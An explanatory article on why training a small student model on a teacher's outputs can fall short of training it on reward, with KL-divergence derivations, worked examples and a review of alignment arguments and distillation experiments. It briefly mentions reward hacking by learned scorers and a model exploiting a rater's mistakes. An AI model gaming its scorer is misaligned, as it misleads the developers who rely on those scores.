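# Why fine-tuning a student model on a teacher's outputs can fall short of training it on reward

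## What supervised distillation and reward-driven training ask of a student

A developer may have a large language model that solves mathematics problems well but is expensive to run, and may want a small model with much the same skill. The developer can train the small model, called the *student*, in two ways. In *supervised distillation*, the student learns to reproduce texts written by the large model, called the *teacher*. In *reward-driven training*, which uses reinforcement learning (RL), the student makes its own attempts at a task, each attempt receives a score, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

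Both methods adjust the same parameters in the student and can start from the same list of problems. Supervised distillation trains the student to match the teacher's outputs, while reward-driven training trains it to get a higher score. A small student usually cannot match a large teacher exactly, so the two objectives can favor different changes to those parameters.

### Tokens, policies and verifiers

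A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and the text so far, the model computes a number, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as softmax turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is therefore a product, with one factor for each token:

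S(y|x) = S(y₁|x) × S(y₂|x, y₁) × S(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

The logarithm turns this product into a sum, which is why training can work on a long text one token at a time.

In RL, a *policy* is a rule that gives a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A *rollout* is one complete attempt by the model, from the prompt to the end marker, and a *verifier* is anything that scores a rollout. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model, describes two simple verifiers. For mathematics, a rule compares the student's final answer with the known one, and for programming, software runs the student's code against test cases. RL of this kind is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A second neural network can also do the scoring, but DeepSeek's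 researchers avoided this for reasoning tasks because they had found such scorers prone to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score in a way its designers did not want.

### Two meanings of "distillation"

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, used "distillation" for a method in which a small network learns to match all the probabilities that a large one produces. They argued that a teacher's probabilities for wrong answers also carry information. A good image classifier rarely mistakes a BMW for a garbage truck, but it does so far more often than it mistakes one for a carrot. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training examples. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned to recognise them from the probabilities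 the teacher gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, applied knowledge distillation to machine translation. Their word-level method matches the teacher's full distribution over the next word at each position. Their sequence-level method is meant to match the teacher's distribution over whole sentences. There are far too many possible sentences to list, so the teacher produced one high-probability translation of each source sentence, and the student trained on it as if it were ordinary text. That translation held on average only about 1–2% of the teacher's probability, but training on it beat word-level matching on English to German.

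Most people now use "distillation" for something close to this shortcut. In *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives the everyday meaning as training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is practical because it needs only text, whereas matching probabilities requires access to the teacher's internals and, in its usual form, a vocabulary that both models share. Supervised distillation here means training on texts sampled from the teacher. It is a case of *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), which raises the probability of given target texts token by token, whoever wrote them.

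### The two objectives

Write T(y|x) for the probability that the teacher gives to response y, S(y|x) for the student's probability, and r(x,y) for the reward. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, set the two objectives next to each other. With a teacher as the source of the training texts, they read:

Supervised distillation: minimise the average of −log S(y|x), where y comes from the teacher.

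Reward-driven training: maximise the average of r(x,y), where y comes from the student.

The quantity −log S(y|x) is zero when the student is certain to write y, and grows without limit as the probability of y approaches zero. The supervised objective doesn't include the reward, so a wrong answer from the teacher counts as much as a right one. The teacher is part of the reward-driven objective only if it is also the verifier.

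Supervised distillation minimises the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures the mismatch between two probability distributions. Its value depends on which distribution the average is taken over. Let Eₜ stand for an average over the teacher's samples and Eₛ for an average over the student's.

Forward KL: KL(T‖S) = Eₜ[log T(y|x) − log S(y|x)]

Reverse KL: KL(S‖T) = Eₛ[log S(y|x) − log T(y|x)]

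Both are zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise. Forward KL weighs most heavily what the teacher does and the student does not, and reverse KL the opposite. Adding and subtracting the teacher's own log-probability then gives the link to SFT:

Eₜ[−log S(y|x)] = Eₜ[−log T(y|x)] + Eₜ[log T(y|x) − log S(y|x)]

= H(T) + KL(T‖S)

H(T) is the teacher's entropy, a measure of how varied its responses are. It does not depend on the student, so minimising the left-hand side is the same as minimising forward KL. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the same identity for a single token. Both meanings of "distillation" can therefore lead to the same optimum, an exact copy of the teacher. They differ in how much of the teacher's distribution each training example reveals.

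Reward-driven training has no unique optimum, because all students that always earn the top reward are equally good, however they word their answers. In practice, developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, β × KL(S‖S₀), where S is the student, S₀ is the model before RL, and β sets the penalty's strength. This keeps the student close to S₀, which need not be close to a teacher.

### One sum, two updates

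*On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates the contrast with an arithmetic question that the student wrongly answers with 21. Suppose the question is "What is 5 + 2 × 3?" and only three responses are possible, with the invented probabilities below. A verifier gives 1 for the answer 11 and 0 for anything else. For simplicity, suppose also that each whole response is a single choice with its own logit. The last two columns show how far and in which direction each method pushes that logit on average, up to a constant step size.

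| Response | Teacher | Student | Reward | Push from supervised distillation | Push from reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1 | +0.80 | +0.075 |
| 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | −0.10 | +0.1125 |
| 5 + 2 = 7, 7 × 3 = 21 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.1875 |

The supervised push on a response is the teacher's probability minus the student's. The reward push is the student's probability times the response's reward minus the student's average reward, which is 0.25 here, with the subtraction done first. Both methods make the wrong answer less likely. They differ on the middle row, a correct solution that the teacher seldom writes. Supervised distillation makes this solution less likely because the student already writes it more often than the teacher does. Reward-driven training makes it more likely, and pushes it up more than the teacher's most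 common solution because the student writes it more often than that one.

The supervised loss starts at 2.18 nats, of which 0.39 is the teacher's entropy and 1.79 is forward KL. If training succeeds completely, the loss falls to 0.39 and the student is right 95% of the time, like its teacher. If reward-driven training succeeds completely, the student is right 100% of the time and may use any mixture of the two correct solutions.

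Update sizes also vary between tokens within a response. If the teacher's text begins "2 × 3", and the student gives the opening "2" a probability of only 0.10, the update on that token is large. After "2 × 3 =", the student is already nearly certain of "6", so that token changes almost nothing. Supervised distillation therefore mostly changes the student where it differs from the teacher, in this case on the order of operations.

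The student receives one reward for each whole attempt. *DeepSeek-R1* describes a common procedure for using these rewards, introduced in an earlier DeepSeek paper, *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The student makes a group of attempts at the same question, sixteen in the case of R1. Each attempt gets an *advantage*, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the sixteen are right, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so in the wrong solution the correct step "7 × 3 = 21" is penalized as much as the mistaken "5 + 2". Over many attempts, tokens that often lead to wrong answers collect more penalties than those that don't. If all sixteen attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the question contributes nothing to training.

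Jiang and colleagues also show that SFT can be treated as a form of RL. Its update is what RL would produce if the reward were 1/S(y|x) for reproducing the target text exactly and zero for everything else, including correct answers worded differently. The two methods therefore share much of their machinery, but the reward that SFT implies is odd because it grows as the student's probability of writing the target, S(y|x), falls.

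### Three choices that usually travel together

Researchers who compare SFT with RL usually change several things at once. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) point out in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* that the objective, the optimisation procedure, and the source and density of the feedback all differ, so an effect of one can be mistaken for an effect of another. It helps to ask separately whether the student or the teacher generates the text, how dense the feedback is, and whether the target is the teacher's behaviour or the task's result.

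| Method | Who generates the text | Feedback | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised distillation | Teacher | Every token | Teacher's behaviour |
| RL with a verifier | Student | One score per attempt | Task's result |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Every token | Teacher's behaviour |
| SFT on the student's own correct answers | Student | Every token of attempts that pass | Task's result |

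Training is *on-policy* when the student learns from its own rollouts and *off-policy* when the text comes from another source. Off-policy training leaves a mismatch, called *exposure bias*, between the contexts in the training text and those the student's own output creates. How much this matters seems to depend on the rest of the training setup. *DeepSeekMath* compares two ways of fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on its own correct answers, sampling them either from the model as it was before this training or from the current model. The two versions performed about equally early on, but the one trained on fresh samples later did clearly better. Piskorz and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's token probabilities on three reasoning tasks and varied the source of the training text. The best average accuracy was 72% with the student's text and 73% with the teacher's. Their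 study also separates the source of the text from the direction of KL, since a developer with the teacher's full probabilities can compute forward or reverse KL at each token of any text.

Density is how much feedback the student gets on each attempt. SFT provides a target for every token, while a verifier that checks final answers provides one number per attempt, however long the attempt is. Thinking Machines compare RL to playing chess without a coach and learning only who won, and supervised distillation to watching a grandmaster play from positions that a novice seldom reaches. RL can also use denser feedback. *DeepSeekMath* describes a variant that scores every reasoning step, which did better than scoring the outcome alone. But more feedback is not always better. In *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tried on-policy distillation,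 in which the student writes and the teacher scores its tokens, and kept the scores for only one or two well-chosen tokens per attempt. In most cases, the students did as well as or better than they did with scores on every token.

The training target determines what a perfectly trained student would be. On-policy distillation is mechanically like RL, but a student that fully optimized its objective would still be a copy of the teacher. SFT on the student's own correct answers trains it to succeed at the task, because a verifier selects the texts, even though the method resembles imitation. Much of the argument about copying and reward depends on this choice of target, but much of the experimental evidence comes from comparisons that also vary the source of the text or the density of the feedback.

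### Where the choice has mattered

In AI safety research, the choice arises when a model learns from a more capable overseer, such as a person working with AI assistance. The overseer can do the task and let the model copy, or can rate what the model does. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano acknowledges that copying is attractive because a perfect copy never does anything its user would not do. He argues, however, that most realistic systems cannot copy a human exactly in any rich domain, which removes this guarantee, and he calls maximising a rater's score a sensible fallback. But a model under pressure to score well may find the rater's mistakes.

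The other setting is the training of small reasoning models, where cost matters as much as quality. DeepSeek trained a large model, R1-Zero, by RL alone, and its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek trained its small models by supervised distillation instead. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), the students based on Alibaba's Qwen models trained on about 800,000 samples curated with R1, and DeepSeek reported that its distilled students outperformed the small models it tried to train directly with RL.

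That result concerns RL as a replacement for copying, but RL can also improve a student that has already learned by copying. In figures that Thinking Machines reproduce from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a student scored 55.0% on the same competition after off-policy distillation and 67.6% after further RL, which took 17,920 hours of processor time. Some developers now alternate the two methods. RLHF Book's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* describes the recipe for MAI-Thinking-1, a June 2026 model: RL produces three specialist models, SFT on their reasoning combines their skills in a single student, and that student goes through a final round of RL.

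## When the student cannot do what the teacher does

A student that copied its teacher perfectly would be as good at the task as the teacher, so the case against copying begins with students that cannot manage this. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano makes that case in three steps:

1. The student cannot reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly. A machine may outperform people at many things and still be unable to match them at others.
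2. Training then yields an approximation, and the closest approximation need not keep the property that made the teacher worth copying.
3. A developer who wants that property should therefore not use closeness to the teacher as the target.

### Stacking blocks

Christiano gives the example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. In 95% of trials the person succeeds in about three seconds, and in the other 5% the pile collapses. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail in nearly the same way as the person. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by failing every time, because the person sometimes fails but never stacks slowly.

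The word "never" may make this look like a trick with zero probabilities. So suppose the person also stacks slowly once in 10,000 trials, which leaves fast success at 94.99%. The robot can choose any mixture of slow success and failure. Let R stand for those two outcomes, to which the teacher gives a total probability T(R) of 0.0501. Let Tᵣ be the teacher's distribution restricted to R, with both probabilities divided by 0.0501 so that they add up to one. For any robot policy S, the reverse KL splits into two terms:

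KL(S‖T) = KL(S‖Tᵣ) − log T(R)

Only the first term depends on the robot, and it is zero when S equals Tᵣ. The closest copy therefore fails 99.8% of the time (0.05/0.0501) and stacks slowly the other 0.2%.

Forward KL is infinite for every policy the robot has, because the teacher often stacks fast and the robot cannot. We can still compare policies by assuming that the robot succeeds fast with some tiny fixed probability, which adds the same large constant to every policy's score. The rest of the score is T(R) × KL(Tᵣ‖Sᵣ), where Sᵣ is the robot's mixture of slow success and failure. This term is also zero only when the mixture equals Tᵣ. The table gives both measures in nats.

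| Robot's policy | Reverse KL | Forward KL above its minimum | Towers stacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails 99.8%, stacks slowly 0.2% | 2.99 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Fails 50%, stacks slowly 50% | 5.41 | 0.03 | 50% |
| Fails 1%, stacks slowly 99% | 9.09 | 0.23 | 99% |
| Always stacks slowly | 9.21 | Infinite | 100% |

Reversing the KL does not help imitation here, because both directions rank the four policies in exactly the wrong order. Forward KL even gives an infinite penalty to a robot that never drops the blocks, because the person sometimes drops them. Training the robot to fool a judge works no better. A judge who sees one trial and has to say whether the person or the robot produced it would be right 97.5% of the time about a robot that always fails, and almost always right about one that always stacks slowly.

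A reward of 1 for stacked blocks and 0 for a collapse is highest for the last row, but the robot still has to discover slow stacking. If it starts from the closest copy, it succeeds about once in 500 attempts, so a group of sixteen attempts has a 3% chance of containing a success. If the person never stacks slowly, the closest copy never does either, and RL from that starting point has no successes to reinforce. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy can also limit how often the robot succeeds. With the closest copy as S₀ and a penalty of β × KL(S‖S₀), the best policy has odds of success of e^(1/β)/500, so the robot stacks the blocks 98% of the time at β = 0.1 but only 1.5% of the time at β = 0.5.

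The example also depends on how often the teacher fails. The closest copy keeps the teacher's ratio of slow successes to failures, which is 1 to 500 here. If the teacher failed only once in 100,000 trials and still stacked slowly once in 10,000, the closest copy would succeed 91% of the time. Deleting the failed trials from the demonstrations would leave slow stacking as the only demonstrated behavior the robot can copy, but someone would have to act as a verifier and check which trials failed.

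### How close is close enough

Christiano's second premise does not hold for very good copies, so the argument applies to students that are far from their teachers. If the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes differ by at most δ, then their average rewards, on a scale from 0 to 1, also differ by at most δ. A copy within 0.01 of its teacher therefore succeeds at most one percentage point less often. The robot that always fails is at a distance of 0.95 from the person, so the bound allows it to succeed up to 95 percentage points less often.

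Researchers in imitation learning call this situation *misspecification*. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, distinguish the error it causes from errors due to imperfect optimisation and too few demonstrations. More data or computation can reduce the latter two, but neither can help a student whose possible policies do not include the teacher's. For one method, they prove that the student's shortfall is at most a multiple of the distance between the teacher's policy and the closest one available to the student, plus a term that shrinks with more demonstrations. In the blocks example, the robot could fail every time and still be within that bound.

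Espinosa-Dice and colleagues take their examples from robotics. A self-driving car may not recognise the hand gestures that a human driver responds to. A robot may be able to finish a backflip from the halfway point but be unable to reach that point. Another may bring a peg close to a hole as a person would, then fail to insert it because it lacks a sense of touch. Since such a learner has to make some mistakes, they argue that it needs to interact with its environment to find out which ones are serious. Their method infers a reward from the demonstrations and trains the learner on it by RL. They prove that it helps to start some of this practice from situations that good policies within the learner's reach would visit, as well as from those the expert visits.

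For models that write one token at a time, longer text can make the problem worse. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that when no available student matches the source of the text, next-token training can, in the worst case, end with an error larger than the best available student's by a factor that grows in proportion to the text's length. According to the paper, an efficient algorithm is unlikely to do much better. The result may have little bearing on ordinary language models, since the paper also cautions that its measure of mismatch may not be meaningful for pretraining them.

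The comparison with robots is also weak because a robot may be physically unable to stack blocks in three seconds, while a language model can write any token but has difficulty working out which one suits the context. In a second version of Christiano's example, which fits language models better, the robot attempts the teacher's fast motion and the tower falls every time. Similarly, a small model can write the first line of an expert's solution but lack the skill to continue.

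### Why copying can be harder than the task

Christiano has since argued for adding reward to imitation ("imitation+RL") when the answers are long or complex. He thinks imitating an expert exactly is generally much harder than solving the problem the expert is solving. He also sees no reason for an approximate copy to keep the useful properties of the original. For example, a motion that resembles picking up a glass may not pick up the glass.

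Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, has made the related point that imitation wastes capacity, because an imitator has to predict a person's quirks and habitual errors whether or not they matter, while a learner that pursues a goal can ignore whatever doesn't affect it. The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen accepted this for chess, where RL needs far less data than imitating a person would, but expected a smaller difference in tasks that depend on understanding people, because the RL learner has to model people too.

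Christiano's other reason is that a student trained token by token has to predict each token from the ones before it, which can be harder than producing a whole answer. In an example from *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025), a program picks two large prime numbers at random, multiplies them to get m, and prints a document stating that the prime factors of m are those two numbers. This is quick because the program knows the factors before it prints the product. A language model given "The prime factors of m are" has to factor m to continue as the program would, which the paper assumes is infeasible for large numbers. If a model were instead rewarded for correctly stating the prime factors of any number it chose, it could pick one that is easy to factor, such as 15.

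This obstacle seems less serious when the teacher is also a language model, because it too produced each token from the text before it. The problem still arises when the teacher's text leaves out some of the work behind it. For example, a person may draft the conclusion before the argument, and a reasoning model's published answer may omit the reasoning that led to it.

Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* compares two ways of training an imitator. In adversarial training, a second model is trained to distinguish the imitator's answers from a person's, and the imitator is rewarded for fooling it. If there is an efficient way to imitate the person, an imitator can score well by using it. Training on log-probabilities, as SFT does, has no known guarantee like this, and it also makes failure harder to notice. If people always solve their Sudoku puzzles and the imitator never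 does, the second model can detect the difference by checking the grids. A log-probability is harder to interpret, because even a perfect imitator's loss depends on how varied the human answers are. But an imitator trained adversarially may still differ from a person in ways that are important and hard to detect.

### Imitation and reward in iterated amplification

Christiano is interested in students that cannot do what their teachers do partly because of *iterated amplification*, a proposal for training AI systems on tasks too complex for people to demonstrate or judge directly. William Saunders (William_S, 2019) describes the version based on imitation in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*. Experts first show how to break problems into smaller pieces and combine the results, and a model learns to imitate them. In the amplification step, many copies of the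 model work together on harder problems. In the distillation step, a model learns to produce on its own what the group produced. The two steps then repeat.

Suppose the group makes a hundred calls to the model to answer one question. The student has to produce the same answer in a single call. If it succeeds, the next group is made up of better models and can do more, but the student stays the same size. Christiano has said that in this setting the student will never have enough capacity to imitate the group exactly. Once the group can do more than the student could ever learn to do, he expects even the closest possible imitation to give poor results, unless someone finds a much more sophisticated definition of "close".

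The alternative is to have the group score the student's answers. Saunders claims that, without computational limits, this would not change what the system can do. In the update he calls imitation, the computer samples many candidate answers, the overseer scores each, and training raises the probability of the best one. In the RL update, the model samples an answer, and training changes that answer's probability in proportion to the overseer's score. With infinite computation and perfect distillation, both updates would lead the model to the answer that the overseer rates highest.

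In the comments, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that neither update sounds like imitation. Shah pointed out that if an ordinary reward replaces the overseer's score, the first update becomes a simple form of RL with random search. Shah thought imitation would mean asking the overseer for its own answers and training on those. Saunders replied that the person being imitated can search through every possible answer, so an imitator can behave the same way.

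The objection seems right about overseers in general. An overseer that searches only briefly, perhaps for safety, may give an answer other than the one it would rate highest. A student that copies the overseer then learns the answer it gave, while a student trained on its ratings learns the answer it would rate highest. The claimed agreement also assumes perfect distillation, which means assuming that Christiano's first premise is false.

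Saunders's practical comparison does not need that assumption. Imitation may converge faster from good human examples, because it does not need to explore, and it may produce fewer surprises. RL may do better when the examples are poor or hard to reproduce exactly. Saunders was most optimistic about systems that could use either, depending on the situation. In the same discussion, Christiano explained that he normally uses "imitation learning" more broadly than SFT, for methods such as inferring a reward from demonstrations and then maximising it, with token-by-token copying as a starting point.

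### Teachers who adapt to the student

Wei Dai suggests that the overseer could address the capacity problem by simplifying its behaviour, as an adult does when teaching a child. It could make the lessons gradually harder, back down when the student stops learning, and try another approach. In the blocks example this works at once, because the person only has to slow down. Christiano had already considered asking the teacher to "dumb down" its behaviour, but he worried that finding a method within the student's abilities could be much harder than doing the task. A mathematician can prove a theorem without knowing which steps a particular beginner can follow. Trial and error would reveal those steps, but only if someone measures how well the student does after each lesson. That measurement is in effect a reward, though it is used to choose the lessons and not to train the student directly.

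Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* gives Christiano's more formal version. Hugh is a human overseer, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is a second AI system that looks at each performance and guesses which of them produced it. Arthur is trained to pass for Hugh, while Hugh tries to pass for Arthur but must still complete the task every time. If Eva learns that only Hugh stacks blocks in three seconds, Hugh slows down, and Arthur then has a successful performance it can copy.

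The procedure works when Hugh and Arthur can each do the task in a way that Eva cannot tell from the other's. This "intersection" of the two can be much weaker than either one. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection can't move at all. Cohen suggested that the scheme might therefore combine the worst of both worlds, or at least do no better than imitation.

The new scheme clearly does better than imitation on the blocks, since Hugh changes the behavior to be imitated. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives another case, a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the AI system cannot. Eva may learn that anyone who collects a star is human. A system trained to satisfy her could then chase stars and score badly, even if it could match the human's score by other means. Under the new scheme, the human stops collecting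 stars and looks for another way to score.

The scheme is demanding because Hugh needs to understand what Eva has learned, and may need other AI systems to help him act on it. Eva also has to be able to tell success from failure, which is most of what a verifier does. Christiano prefers the scheme to a plain reward for safety reasons. The AI systems in it optimise only their performance at guessing or passing for someone else, so he thinks a carefully engineered catastrophe is much less likely. Going from the intersection to Arthur's full abilities would take a further bootstrapping process, and Christiano was unsure how often that would work.

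Cohen also questioned whether there was a problem to solve. Cohen argued that an imitator that approximates ideal prediction well will learn every human behavior it is able to learn. It might fail as the robot does if it has too few examples or approximates badly. In Cohen's view, wanting more than this is just wishing for safe general AI.

With the numbers above, the robot learns everything it can. It learns both to fail and to stack slowly, in about the same ratio as the person. More examples would only make the 99.8% more precise. Cohen's formal guarantee is that a predictor converges to the true human policy if it gives that policy some initial probability. Christiano's first premise is that this policy isn't available to the student. So the disagreement is mostly about how far a real student falls short, which experiments can measure.

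### Capacity gaps in language models

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. One comparison used two teachers of similar size, one that wrote long, reflective reasoning and one that wrote short solutions. The other used teachers with 72 billion and 3 billion parameters. The researchers kept only problems that both teachers in a pair had solved, so wrong answers from a teacher cannot explain the results. The table shows differences in average score on five mathematics benchmarks for the students from the Qwen2.5 family.

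| Student's parameters | Long reasoning minus short | Large teacher minus small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −4.7 | −3.5 |
| 1.5 billion | −7.1 | −0.8 |
| 3 billion | −3.1 | +0.3 |
| 7 billion | +1.7 | +6.6 |
| 14 billion | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| 32 billion | +13.7 | +6.5 |

The smallest students did better with simpler training examples, and the largest did better with harder ones. Students from the Llama family followed much the same pattern. Some of the differences are too small to mean much. The increments between scores suggest that two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so one more correct answer on either would add 0.5 to 0.7 points to the average. The results in the long-reasoning column are more convincing than those in the other column.

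A stronger teacher can also produce a worse student when the student learns from the teacher's full probabilities. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students this way from scratch, with models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. As the teacher improved, the students improved at first but eventually got worse. The KL divergence between teacher and student rose with the teacher's ability in every case. Busbridge and colleagues attribute the effect to a gap in learning capacity, which includes both what the student can represent and how well training can optimise it. They treat a difference in size as a special case of this gap. They measured success by how well the student predicted ordinary text, so the result does not show how such students would do on reasoning tasks.

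Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, reran the experiments of Li and colleagues with the same data and training settings, and added the students' scores before distillation. Distillation had made the student worse in most cases, so the original study was mostly comparing how much damage each teacher did. Kajitsuka and colleagues do not settle on a cause, but the possible causes they list include forgetting, a mismatch in style, and teacher solutions of lower quality than the student's earlier training data. They also found that one published remedy for the capacity gap appeared to work largely because the training settings made fewer updates.

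They then chose 15 tasks, mostly logic and language puzzles, on which the teachers were more than 30 percentage points ahead of the students on average. They used every example each teacher had solved, since a developer would have no reason to discard the problems that only the stronger teacher can do. Distillation consistently helped on 11 tasks when they compared a large teacher with a smaller one, and on 10 when they compared long reasoning with short. Signs of a capacity gap appeared on 8 of the 11 and on 2 of the 10. Where the two teachers differed a lot in ability, the better teacher's students did as well as the other's or better, mostly because it supplied more correct examples rather than better reasoning in each one.

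Kajitsuka and colleagues conclude that the gap does not consistently dominate. That is a fair summary of both comparisons together, although an effect seen in 8 out of 11 cases is not rare. Most of these results come from single training runs and small test sets. A developer choosing a teacher will probably find the count less useful than the finding that a much stronger teacher tends to work better.

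Size may also be a poor measure of capacity. In *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained students on solutions from two strong teachers. For each problem, one training set used the solution to which the student already assigned the highest probability, and the other used the one with the lowest. After one pass through the data, the 8-billion-parameter student did better with the likely solutions on nine of the ten benchmarks. After five passes, it did better with the unlikely ones on nine, including the MATH benchmark, where it scored 93.0% with unlikely solutions and 92.0% with likely ones. The 1.5-billion-parameter student, also after five passes, scored 44.4% on MATH with unlikely solutions and 57.6% with likely ones. A student that looks unable to learn from a teacher may therefore just need longer training, at least if it is large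 enough.

The students in that experiment differed in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model was a mathematics specialist, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models came from a newer generation than the rest. Each score was also the best of twenty checkpoints, which inflates them all. Li and colleagues had found that long reasoning and large teachers hurt a small mathematics specialist less than a general model of the same size, and they suspected that missing subject knowledge was a key cause. If so, some of the apparent limit on capacity is missing knowledge that further training could supply.

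The failures look much like the robot's. On a problem about the tangent function, Dang and colleagues' smallest student, trained on unlikely solutions, repeated the question and then wrote "2023" over and over. The 3-billion-parameter student began with a sensible identity but got stuck repeating it, while the 7-billion-parameter student reached the right answer. Li and colleagues found that training on long reasoning or a large teacher's solutions mainly shifted the probabilities of stylistic words such as "wait" and "But". The small students may have learned the teacher's style faster than its way of solving problems. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes the general pattern, in which a student can keep getting closer to its teacher without its error on the task falling.

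These experiments support Christiano's first two premises, but they compare students trained on different teacher outputs, so they have little bearing on whether training on reward would do better. A student too weak to copy a good solution may also be too weak to find one on its own. DeepSeek's small models did better by copying R1, a far larger model, than by RL alone.

Several groups have instead tried to adapt the teaching to the student, much as Wei Dai proposed. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student on a mixture of one part long reasoning to four parts short. It averaged 45.9, against 43.4 when trained on short reasoning alone and 40.3 on long alone. They do not compare these scores with the student's score before training. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes testing fit directly by giving the student part of a correct solution, letting it continue several times,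 and counting how often it reaches the right answer. This measures the follow-through that the robot with the peg lacked. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) adds a training phase that aligns the teacher with the student before ordinary distillation begins. Its tests cover two model families, with teachers 3.7 and 6 times the size of their students, and four reasoning benchmarks. One adapted teacher can serve many students, so the extra phase need not be repeated for each, but the method remains untested on larger pairs, such as a 7-billion-parameter teacher with a 1.5-billion-parameter student.

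## Which mistakes each objective punishes most

The training objective determines which mistakes a student makes when it cannot match its teacher. In the blocks example, forward and reverse KL led to the same bad choice because the robot could not do the one thing the person did well. The two objectives can lead to different choices when the student can do everything the teacher does but cannot keep those behaviors separate.

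Forward KL sums T(y) × log(T(y)/S(y)) over all possible responses y. A term is large if the teacher often writes the response and the student almost never does. A response that the teacher never writes adds nothing to the sum, however often the student writes it. It increases the sum only indirectly, by leaving the student less probability for the teacher's responses.

The terms of reverse KL are S(y) × log(S(y)/T(y)), so the penalty is large for responses that the student writes and the teacher almost never would. Leaving out one of the teacher's responses adds no direct penalty.

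### Two correct methods and a wrong hybrid

Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem by method A or method B, both correct, with probability 0.4995 each. With the remaining probability of 0.001, it produces X, a hybrid of the two that gives a wrong answer. Suppose also that a small student sometimes switches methods partway through a solution, and that training can produce only two versions of this student. One uses both methods and often produces X, while the other nearly always uses A.

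| | A | B | X | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Student that spreads | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.46 | 70% |
| Student that commits | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.61 | 0.64 | 99% |

Forward KL gives a better score to the student that is wrong 30% of the time. The committed student scores badly because it gives B a probability of only 0.01, which adds 0.4995 × log(0.4995/0.01) = 1.95 to its total. The spreading student writes the wrong hybrid, X, 300 times as often as the teacher, but the forward KL term for X is slightly negative, at −0.006. In reverse KL, the same mistake adds 0.30 × log(0.30/0.001) = 1.71.

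A reward of 1 for each correct answer would also favour the committed student, which would average 0.99 against the spreading student's 0.70. But reverse KL, like forward KL, does not depend on whether an answer is correct. If A were a wrong method that the teacher used half the time, the student committed to A would still have a reverse KL of 0.64, but it would be right only 1% of the time, while the spreading student would be right 35% of the time. Reverse KL therefore helps with accuracy when the teacher's common responses are right and its rare ones are wrong.

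### Reward with a penalty as a target distribution

Reward-driven training can also be written as an attempt to match a distribution, if it includes the KL penalty that ties the student to its starting model S₀. Leaving out the prompt, the quantity to maximise is:

J(S) = Eₛ[r(y)] − β × KL(S‖S₀)

Now define a target distribution P, where Z is the constant that makes its probabilities add up to one:

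P(y) = S₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The reverse KL from the student to this target is:

KL(S‖P) = Eₛ[log S(y) − log S₀(y) − r(y)/β + log Z]

= KL(S‖S₀) − Eₛ[r(y)]/β + log Z

Multiplying by β and rearranging gives:

J(S) = β × log Z − β × KL(S‖P)

The first term does not depend on the student, so maximising J is the same as minimising reverse KL to P. If the student can represent P exactly, P is the optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as updating a belief, with S₀ as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence from the reward.

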